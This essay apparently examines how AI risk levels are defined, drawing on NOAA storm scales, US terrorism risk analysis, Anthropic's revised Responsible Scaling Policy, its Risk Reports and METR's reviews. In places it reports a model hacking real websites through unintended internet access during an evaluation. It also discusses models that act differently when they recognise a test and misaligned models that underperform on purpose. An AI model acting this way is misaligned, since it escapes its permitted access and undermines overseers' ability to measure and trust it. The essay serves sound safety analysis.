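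The main objection to numerical estimates is the lack of data. Researchers can study past attacks on hospitals, but they have no comparable records for an AI-designed epidemic, so a precise-looking percentage may rest on little more than a few people's guesses.

Supporters of risk estimates can reply that capability thresholds contain the same guesses, less visibly. Deciding that a model becomes dangerous when it builds ten exploits out of 20 requires assumptions about attackers, defences and damage. Writing those assumptions down lets others challenge them and shows where more testing would help. In the hospital example, the developer would learn more from testing repeated attempts than from refining its estimate of what a shutdown would cost. It could also publish the range from 0.02 to 0.13, but it would then need a rule for how to act when its limit falls within the range.

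The reply is a good reason to produce estimates, but not to base the decision to release a model solely on a single figure. Koessler and colleagues advised in 2024 that such estimates are more useful for setting thresholds than for replacing them, and that advice still fits the evidence.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic relied on written argument more than on numbers when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the system of AI Safety Levels, under which a more capable model needed stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy had also implied a pause in development or release if the safeguards were not ready, a commitment that the new version dropped.

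The policy still includes capability thresholds. For each one, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. At the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer at this threshold make a "strong argument" that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

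The two columns differ more at the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic recommends security that could probably stop even well-resourced states from stealing a model. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and better tests of its safeguards, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that standard alone.

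Appendix B explains that Anthropic still uses the safety level labels for existing protections, so the policy continues to mention ASL-3. For more capable future models, Anthropic found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should make. Reaching a threshold now mainly requires the developer to justify the risk, rather than to install a particular set of safeguards as before.

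Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The first is that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

In the hospital example, suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. All 40 criminal groups can now use it, and the estimate rises to 0.2 shutdowns a year, or one every five years. Even if the first developer blocked every malicious request, the figure would stay the same, because the criminals would use the other model. But this depends on the two models being equally capable, and a developer that is clearly ahead of its competitors can still reduce the risk by waiting.

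The policy partly recognises this. If Anthropic has a model at the AI research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it commits to delaying development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also commits to matching competitors at this threshold if they all have strong safeguards. In his newsletter critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that neither commitment covers the situation he considers most likely, where a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

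The second reason is that, according to Anthropic, AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its own experience supports this. The first version of the policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level. A year later Anthropic removed the figure because the science of testing could not support a precise margin. It also stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the previous one.

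The problem grew as models improved. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the existing threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This is good evidence that a fixed test can become outdated, but a company can still commit to a fixed standard of security without knowing which test will trigger it.

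Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still choose to pause in circumstances the policy does not mention, and later versions reworded some thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on 2 December 2026.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and note where the company's practice has differed from the previous report's description. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from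 misalignment or automated research.

The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the models themselves, rests on eight claims. Most use words for likelihood, such as the claims that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely". Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic divides each type of risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm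 that safeguards would fail to prevent.

This has the same structure as the hospital example, but without the numbers, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that if models had strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too. Its claims supported a rating of "very low" risk, which it raised to "low" because of the uncertainty. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell how large that adjustment was or whether different assumptions would have led to "moderate".

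Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour as reliably as the argument required. During one evaluation a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three of those cases it hacked real websites. By his account, Anthropic discovered this only later, when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses that ordinary readers could not easily have seen. METR examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The report relied partly on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence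 that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

METR's reviews of the August report differed in how much the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. For the section on automated research, METR received extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

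The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. Reviewers are supposed to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its review of the automated research section in November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. A Risk Report is therefore a periodic assessment, too slow to serve as an alert.

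### Whether flexible arguments weaken the commitment

Critics object most strongly to the freedom the policy gives Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that the safety levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic must make a strong argument, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. Nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. He thinks a company with enough at stake can always convince itself that its argument is strong, and that even readers who trust Anthropic may not want every other developer to judge its own arguments.

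Williams and Freund share some of these concerns. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments or competitors to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends a release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

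They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. The old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also doubted that the company would have paused. Because the commitment was burdensome, the company had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, or to play down the additional risk so that it could use the exception. They concluded that it was better to be honest about these limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

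The Risk Reports provide some support for this view. The August report revealed that bioweapon filters had been missing from 133 million contractor chats for 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict Anthropic had reached in February, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in August that his initial scepticism about the reports had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept private. He still argued that companies should honour thresholds even when they later think a particular case should not count. Disclosure helps outsiders judge a company's decision, but it doesn't oblige the company to change it.

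Mowshowitz had earlier argued that version 3.0's commitments were too weak and too vague, so outsiders had to trust Anthropic. He also worried that the company would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and might then be unprepared to pause or not even consider it. A Risk Report could reveal this lack of preparation but would not fix it.

A decision in November 2026 is the best test so far of whether flexibility makes a company more candid. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment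 was uncertain. Anthropic was willing to declare a crossing before any single model had clearly reached the level, which fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives. But companies also have legal reasons to tell investors about risks, so the policy may not explain the disclosure.

The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review when a particular model crosses the threshold, but the declaration was about Anthropic's progress as a whole, so it is unclear whether a review is compulsory. Anthropic itself interprets the policy's wording.

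## The case that hazard forecasting is the wrong model for an adversary

The estimate in the hospital example started from 40 criminal groups that would try to use the model each year. Space weather forecasters can count solar eruptions this way because nothing people do affects how often the Sun erupts. But criminals can learn about a model's safeguards. If the filters look strong, some of the 40 groups may switch to a competitor's model, and if someone finds a gap in the filters, other groups may join in. The number of groups therefore depends partly on the safeguards the developer is trying to assess.

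After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government applied methods developed for reactor safety and natural disasters to terrorism. Critics argued that these methods could mislead when the danger comes from an adaptive adversary, one who observes a defence or a test and changes behaviour in response.

### What the National Research Council found

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security, which also ran the country's colour-coded terror alerts, ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths it expected terrorists to cause with each. Its computer model used an event tree, a branching form of the probabilistic risk assessment used for reactors. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes a tree that divided an attack into 17 stages. The terrorists chose a type of target and an agent, then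 obtained, produced, transported and released it, while the authorities had several chances to stop them. Experts supplied a probability for every branch. In theory, the tree for a single agent could contain 350 million paths.

The model treated a terrorist's choice of anthrax as a random event, like a valve sticking in a reactor. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, called this "a fundamental problem". The committee argued that analysts should work out the probability of an adversary's choice from what the adversary wants, knows and can do, rather than use that probability as an input.

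The committee advised the Department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. Besides its treatment of terrorists, the assessment contained mathematical errors and a disease model that needed data nobody had. The committee considered probability well suited to the task, but wanted the Department to add models in which the attacker sees the defender's investments and responds to them.

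At the request of Congress, a second committee examined six of the Department's models and methods. Its report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), found that only the analysis of natural disasters was good enough to support decisions. Much of the other work multiplied three numbers: the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence).

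For floods, the same formula combines how often a river reaches a given flow, the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the cost of the damage. Analysts can multiply these numbers because a weak levee does not make the river rise more often. Terrorists look for weak defences and valuable targets, so each number depends on the others. The National Research Council accepted the three headings for organising information but considered the multiplication inadequate for terrorism. It also noted that Rasmussen, namesake of the 1975 reactor study behind these methods, warned a year later that the assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

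Even mature risk assessments for natural hazards can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but analysts can estimate that uncertainty and compare their predictions with real floods and earthquakes. Ignoring how attackers respond can bias a terrorism risk assessment in either direction. As the National Research Council explains, analysts overstate the value of a defence if they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

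### A worked example with two targets

Suppose an attacker can strike either of two equally valuable targets, A and B. In the past, 80 per cent of attacks were on A and 20 per cent on B. An attack on an undefended target causes an expected loss of 1. Defending a target halves an attack's chance of success, and therefore the expected loss, but the defender can protect only one target at a time.

A defender who relies on the record will protect A, and the expected loss should then fall from 1 to 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1). But an attacker who sees the defence switches to B, and the loss stays at 1.

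Suppose the defender instead tosses a coin each day to decide which target to protect. Whichever target the attacker chooses, an attacker who knows about the coin but not how it landed has a 50% chance of finding it defended. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 plus 0.5 × 1, or 0.75.

| Defence | Loss if the attacker keeps to the 80/20 pattern | Loss if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect A | 0.6 | 1 |
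| Always protect B | 0.9 | 1 |
| Protect A or B at random, half the time each | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Compared with always protecting A, the coin toss raises the expected loss by 0.15 if the attacker keeps to the old pattern and lowers it by 0.25 if the attacker adapts. The coin toss is better if the chance of adaptation is above 37.5 per cent.

The record is misleading because it reflects choices attackers made under the old defences. Perhaps they preferred A because it was easier to reach. Once the defender protects A, that reason may disappear, along with the 80/20 pattern. Even protecting A on 80 per cent of days, in proportion to past attacks, would do worse than the coin toss, because the attacker would choose B and the expected loss would be 0.9.

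Unpredictability helps the defender because the attacker can no longer tell which target is undefended. The defender can even announce that it chooses by coin toss, as long as each day's result stays secret.

### How the attacker's knowledge changes the risk

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, challenged the formula behind much of the Department's work. One weakness is that it leaves out correlations. Suppose a site has no guards on half of all days, and attackers strike on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a successful attack on a quarter of days. But if the attackers strike only when the guards are away, they succeed on half of all days. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox saw more promise in models where the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence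 before choosing a defence.

A published estimate can also change the risk it describes. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely would then never happen. A less confident attacker might choose the attack the experts considered most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

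Secrecy does not remove the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. The attacker can try only one, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. A defender who follows a conventional analysis predicts plan B and spends the whole budget defending against it.

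But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to plan A. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, whereas splitting the budget saves 576,000. Brown and Cox therefore recommend that the defender hedge by listing the probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

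If the attacker could test both plans in advance, the chance of an attack would fall from 100 to 72 per cent, because the attacker would give up when neither plan worked. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender. But by their own numbers, every attack would now succeed, so the expected toll without any defence would rise from 600,000 to 720,000 even though an attack was less likely.

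Historical success rates can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. But the elite attackers nearly always chose A, so a defender who has only the totals will conclude that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed as type B. If the defender then strengthens the defences against A and pushes attackers towards B, a larger share of each group's attacks will succeed.

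### The reply from supporters of probabilistic analysis

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article by Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between a probability for a terrorist attack and one for a flood or a reactor failure, because both depend on what the analyst currently knows. On this view, analysts can revise an attack probability when defences change, since it was never a fixed property of the world. Ezell and colleagues also claimed only that expected losses are a useful "first-order indicator" of terrorism risk.

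Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show whether the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for information they do not have. They also questioned Ezell's example of successful prediction, a US military research project that aimed to predict political crises with 80 per cent accuracy. An evaluation found that simple models could come close to that target largely by predicting that current conditions would continue. A model that always predicted no change would miss the start and end of every conflict.

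Ezell's general point about probability is sound. In the two-target example, an analyst might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the attacker will see the defence and move. Always protecting A then has an expected loss of 0.84, so the analyst would choose the coin toss. Brown and Cox use probabilities in their own examples. They argue against using the same attack probability for every defence. For the hospital estimate, the developer would need to estimate the number of criminal groups separately for each set of safeguards, and give a range wherever it could not predict how the groups would respond.

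It is harder to settle whether experts can supply those numbers. Brown and Cox's examples prove that the formula can fail, but they don't show how often. The National Research Council reported in 2010 that specialists still disagreed, and that some considered conventional methods reasonable for narrowly defined attacks. The committee recommended exploring models based on game theory, which represent each side's choices as responses to the other's, as an alternative to fixed probabilities, although these models were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

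### Which assumptions of storm forecasting fail

The reasoning in the terrorism debate can help identify which assumptions of storm forecasting would fail for AI, although the debate was not about AI. Those assumptions differ between misuse, where people adapt, and misalignment, where the model itself might adapt.

| Assumption | Solar storms | AI misuse | AI misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source of the danger does not respond to the forecast | Holds | Fails, because attackers can change their targets, methods or models | Fails if the model can learn about the forecast and act on it |
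| Base rates are stable enough to guide forecasts | Holds roughly, over whole solar cycles | Fails when new models or defences change what attackers can do | Doubtful, because a new model may behave differently from the last |
| The instrument is honest, meaning that nothing under measurement distorts the reading on purpose | Holds | Largely holds for tests of the model | Fails if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour |

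A coronal mass ejection arrives at the same time whether or not NOAA issues a watch. Grid operators can reduce the damage, but they cannot change the storm. A warning about a cyberattack can have an advantage over a storm forecast, because it may deter the attackers or send them elsewhere.

NOAA can also use the frequency of G4 storms in past solar cycles as a rough guide to the next cycle. But the number of past cyberattacks depended on the tools and defences of the time, so it became a less useful guide to future attacks once Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Access restrictions and better defences might limit Astra's effect on those attacks.

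Space weather instruments fail, as in the January 2026 storm, but their errors don't depend on how forecasters will use the data. In a test for misuse, the model is usually just a tool, and testers can measure what it does, though attackers might get more out of it with techniques the testers did not try. Predicting harm from the model's ability is less reliable, because the harm also depends on how people respond.

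How well statistics can forecast misalignment depends largely on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and researchers have some evidence that models can do this. If the model behaves the same in tests and ordinary use, its failures resemble those of a machine part, and ordinary statistics can be useful. For example, in the Anthropic evaluation with unintended internet access, the model hacked real websites in about one case in 47,000, and that rate might be a reasonable guide to similar work. But if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate could be badly wrong, and more tests of the same kind would not correct it.

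A single danger level for both misuse and misalignment would hide this difference. In 2010, the National Research Council similarly concluded that no single indicator could meaningfully cover both terrorist attacks and natural disasters.

### What can still be measured

A developer can measure what a model can do without predicting who will use it. A model that can build a working exploit for a web browser has that capability whether criminals, spies or nobody tries to use it. Terrorism analysts can similarly measure how a building withstands a blast. The National Research Council found that studying this is in principle little different from studying how a building withstands wind, and that specialists understand both well. A misaligned model that deliberately underperforms is an exception, because its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

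Knowing a model's abilities also helps people prepare without a forecast of the next attack. Seismologists cannot predict when an earthquake will strike, so authorities concentrate on reducing vulnerability and speeding up recovery. Brown and Cox recommend a similar approach to terrorism, with more spending on infrastructure that can keep working through many kinds of attack or recover quickly from them. An alert that an AI model can break into web browsers would likewise be a reason to fix the browsers, whoever the attackers might be.

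However, leaving out the attacker has a drawback. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave threat a weight of only 20 per cent in most of its risk-based grant formulas, and 10 per cent in some. It also assigned every applicant the same vulnerability, partly because it lacked the staff to assess each one. The National Research Council found that the formula came close to ranking places by population. An AI scale that measured only capability would be more reliable than a forecast of attacks, but hospitals could not use it to judge whether they were likely targets.

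## Where to draw the levels, and how many

Levels are easier to measure when a scale leaves out attackers, but they can still mislead. One level may cover two very different hazards, or the measurement may track the danger most of the time but miss it when it matters. Users of the NOAA scales have run into both problems. Some want more levels, some want fewer, and others want NOAA to measure something else.

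### The Gannon storm and the top of the G scale

The Gannon storm of May 2024 came from a group of sunspots that grew more than twentyfold within ten days. In *The Solar and Geomagnetic Storms in May 2024*, Hayakawa, Ebihara and colleagues (2024) counted 12 X-class flares from the group between 8 and 15 May. At least four of the group's coronal mass ejections combined on the way to Earth. On 9 May NOAA issued a G4 watch, its first since 2005.

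The shock arrived at 17:05 UTC on 10 May, and Kp jumped from 3.7, below storm level, to 7.7. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kp later reached 9 twice, making this the first G5 storm since October 2003. The storm interrupted satellite operations in low orbits. It also disturbed satellite navigation, causing farmers in the American Southwest and Midwest to lose some production. Power grids and airlines took precautions, and Pechkis and colleagues describe the effects on operational systems as minimal.

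A repeat of the strongest storm on record, the Carrington Event of 1859, would also be a G5. One participant in the study by Pechkis and colleagues compared the Carrington and Gannon storms by how fast the magnetic field changed, because faster changes drive stronger currents through power lines. On this measure, G5 begins at roughly 250 to 350 nanotesla per minute. The Gannon storm reached about 240 to 280, and a Carrington-class storm would reach between 1,000 and 6,000. G5 therefore covers both a storm near its lower limit and one that could be 4 to 25 times as strong.

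This is saturation, when a measure has reached its top value and no longer separates strong cases from stronger ones. Kp saturates because an observatory records a 9 for any fluctuation above a fixed size. A grid operator whose emergency list starts at G5 would start it for both storms and couldn't tell from the level which one could cause a catastrophe. Another participant thought that news reports exaggerate the weakest G5 storms and can make the strongest look harmless.

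Kp also doesn't measure how long a storm lasts, although a longer storm gives the currents more time to overheat transformers. Wilkerson and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates a storm of the Gannon storm's magnitude occurs once in 12.5 years, and one of its duration once in 41 years. Its duration was therefore much rarer than its place at the bottom of G5 suggests.

The mild effects don't prove that a storm of this size is harmless, because grid operators had spent about a decade preparing with help from space weather specialists. American power companies must plan for an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre at ground level. Pechkis and colleagues think this work has made storms near the boundary between G4 and G5 less consequential than before. If NOAA had defined its levels by damage, it would have had to lower the rating of such storms as grids improved, and a G5 in 2024 would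 indicate a stronger storm than a G5 in 2003.

### One grid's currents and 38 lost satellites

The levels may even put storms in the wrong order for a particular user. A grid operator outside the United States told Pechkis and colleagues the largest storm-driven current it had observed in each of five storms. The operator's "threshold of interest" is 100 amps.

| Date | Level | Largest current | Share of the operator's threshold |
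|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2021 | G3 | 20 amps | 20% |
| 6 November 2023 | G3 | 12 amps | 12% |
| 2 December 2023 | G3 | 13 amps | 13% |
| 25 March 2024 | G4 | 9 amps | 9% |
| 11 May 2024 | G5 | 36 amps | 36% |

The G4 storm drove less current through this grid than any of the G3 storms. The G5 storm drove the most, but only about a third of the amount that would concern the operator. A procedure starting at G4 would have been used for the 9-amp G4 storm but not for the 20-amp G3 storm. Five storms on one network are too few to show how often a higher-level storm drives less current than a lower-level one.

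The May 2024 storm affected other grids more strongly. Wilkerson and colleagues collect reports of about 30 amps at substations in Mexico, 50 to 62 amps in Russia and a peak of 113 amps in New Zealand. Kp is a worldwide average, whereas a transformer responds to the local field from minute to minute. Latitude and ground conductivity explain some of the difference. Wilkerson and colleagues found that a simple formula combining the two could estimate the largest current at each of 47 American sites.

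Satellite operators have a different problem, because the G scale does not measure atmospheric drag. On 3 February 2022 SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into a temporary orbit only about 210 kilometres up. A G1 storm, the lowest level on the scale, heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand. SpaceX reported up to 50 per cent more drag than on earlier launches, and 38 satellites fell back and burned up.

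G1 conditions occur on more than one day in five, so an operator could hardly cancel a launch every time NOAA forecasts them. The satellites were lost because a weak storm occurred while they were in an unusually low orbit. Pechkis and colleagues call the G scale a poor proxy for how much the atmosphere expands. Some satellite operators asked for a scale of air density instead, but researchers lack the measurements and models to build one. Even with such a scale, drag would still depend on each satellite's size, shape and position.

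### The protons the S scale counts

Airlines rely on the S scale's count of protons above 10 million electron volts (MeV), although the danger to passengers begins at about 500 MeV. The 10 MeV count is an unreliable guide to that danger because eruptions differ in how much of their energy goes into the fastest protons. Two S4 storms could have the same 10 MeV count, but one could send far more protons above 500 MeV and expose passengers to a much higher dose.

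Hayakawa and colleagues report that ground instruments detected extra radiation for about eight hours on 11 May, during the Gannon storm. Only very energetic protons can cause that. In the S4 storm of January 2026, the reported trouble was in space, where the protons probably corrupted readings from the ACE spacecraft. Airlines that follow the usual procedure would have planned to fly lower at S4, but they could not tell from the level alone whether passengers needed the protection.

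Better measurements already exist. NOAA's satellites count protons above 10, 50, 100 and 500 MeV, and Pechkis and colleagues suggest basing the S scale on several of these counts. Protons of 30 to 50 MeV, for instance, can get through a spacesuit and give astronauts higher doses. Another candidate, the D-index, runs from D0 to D8 based on the estimated radiation dose at a given place and altitude. A worldwide version would report the highest dose anywhere at 41,000 feet, near the top of the range for airliners. An airline could then base its procedure on the dose its passengers would receive.

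### More levels, fewer levels or an open-ended index

Many users asked NOAA to add levels above G5. One proposed keeping G5 for magnetic changes of 250 to 1,000 nanotesla per minute and adding a level for each additional 1,000. Under this scheme, the Gannon storm would remain at about G5, and a Carrington-class storm would fall between G6 and G10. The UK's Met Office used a simpler method when it forecast the Gannon storm as a "low" G5.

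NOAA cannot add levels above G5 while the G scale uses Kp, because Kp stops at 9. Participants therefore recommended replacing Kp with Hpo, an index that the German Research Centre for Geosciences designed to behave like Kp but with no upper limit. Hpo also covers 30 minutes instead of three hours. The two indices agree closely at ordinary levels, so NOAA could probably keep G1 to G4 as they are and leave old records unchanged. Hpo would solve the saturation problem, but it is still a worldwide index and would not have ranked the grid operator's five storms correctly.

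Forecasters, by contrast, wanted fewer levels. Many said they would feel more comfortable with three (minor, moderate and strong), and some preferred a plain choice between storm and no storm. Users were less keen. Pechkis and colleagues say in one place that their 25 survey respondents were evenly split on having fewer levels, and in another that most were opposed. Others wanted to keep five levels to match the scales for hurricanes and tornadoes, although the researchers found little evidence that five works better than any other number. For tsunamis, a 12-point scale was preferred to a 6-point one because it saturated less.

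These demands conflict only if forecasts and observations have to use the same levels. Magnetometers can place a storm within a third of a unit of Kp after it happens, but forecasters don't know beforehand which way the magnetic field inside the coronal mass ejection (CME) points. Even a large CME may drive negligible currents if its field lines up with Earth's. One prediction for the January 2026 storm gave a maximum Kp between 5 and 8, which spans four of the five levels.

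Better computer models would not quickly close the gap. Wilkerson and colleagues tested three models of the space around Earth on the Gannon storm, using solar wind measurements taken during the storm. The correlation between the magnetic disturbances the models calculated and those measured on the ground ranged from 0.21 to 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. A forecaster issuing a watch a day earlier does not have those solar wind measurements.

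NOAA's watches and warnings already group the strongest storms together, and only its alerts have a separate level for G5. The sensible extension is an open-ended index for observed storms and a few broad levels for forecasts. An extra named level is worth having only if someone would act differently at it. A grid operator with separate plans for a Gannon and a Carrington storm could use a G6, but it would probably do nothing at G8 that it had not already done at G7.

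Bill Murtagh of the Space Weather Prediction Center, who helped create the original scales, told Space.com in early 2025 that much of the feedback was about separating G5 from "G5+". In *Space weather scales are outdated and confusing*, he said that a different kind of scale would remove the saturation and that the Center could make some progress on it within a couple of years. He expected some of the larger changes to take a decade.

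### AI tests that run out of questions

Kp saturates only in the rarest storms, because the Sun is not getting steadily stronger. But AI models are steadily improving, so any test with a top score is likely to saturate eventually.

This happened when OpenAI assessed Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a model twice as capable could not have scored higher. The replacement test, which OpenAI built from newer flaws to rule out memorised answers, also left some room for higher scores.

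Replacing a saturated AI test is harder than replacing Kp. A magnetometer keeps recording larger fluctuations after Kp has reached 9, so researchers can calculate Hpo for past storms. Once a model has answered every question correctly, the old test can't measure further improvement. Researchers have to write harder questions and test older models on them too, because the new scores mean little without that comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the replacement.

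A developer can also use a measure with no maximum, such as how efficiently a model solves tasks. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test while using far fewer output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). Two models that both solve every task may still differ tenfold in the computing they need, which matters to an attacker who wants to strike many targets. Task length also has no upper limit. Anthropic's early policy tested models on work that would take an expert two to eight hours, and developers can always add longer tasks to such a test.

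Astra has reached the top of OpenAI's scale as well as its test. Critical is the higher of the scale's two levels, so a far more dangerous successor would get the same label. Harder questions would show the difference between the models, but OpenAI would need to add a level or publish a score to tell the public about it.

### Knowledge and real-world help

A test of what a model knows resembles the 10 MeV count. Testers can run it quickly and repeat it for every model, and the score probably rises with the danger. But a person who wants to cause harm also needs practical skill, equipment and the ability to notice mistakes. A model might answer expert questions perfectly and still give instructions that a beginner cannot carry out. A model with a slightly lower score might be better at diagnosing mistakes and explaining how to fix them.

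The thresholds usually concern how much a model would help someone. The lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy is still about significant help for people with basic technical training. The higher one, which now covers novel chemical and biological weapons, is about whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. No set of exam questions measures this help directly, so the developer has to argue why a model's score shows that it has or hasn't reached the threshold.

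Automation can be a poor proxy too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks required a model to automate the work. A model might enormously increase what human hackers can do long before it could work alone, in which case a company that waited for automation would act too late.

Weak testing can also make a score too low. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in steps or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought a large underestimate was unlikely. An attacker would have good reason to use those techniques, so a score obtained without them does not measure what an attacker could get the model to do.

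NOAA could improve the S scale with counts its satellites already collect. For AI, the closest equivalent to the 500 MeV count is a trial that compares volunteers who use the model with volunteers who do not. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers can reasonably use quick tests for most models if they regularly check those tests against a trial and move the cut-off when the two disagree.

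### How AI companies have redrawn their levels

OpenAI's December 2023 framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after safeguards, and could release a model if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. The line between low and medium therefore didn't affect whether a model could be released. In April 2025 the company reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, which, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "map to specific operational commitments".

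Cutting levels that trigger no action makes sense, but the remaining levels are very broad. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same band that summer. The critique from April 2025 had called the Critical threshold "extremely high", and Astra reached it about 16 months later. Outsiders had no public level between High and Critical to help them track progress toward that threshold.

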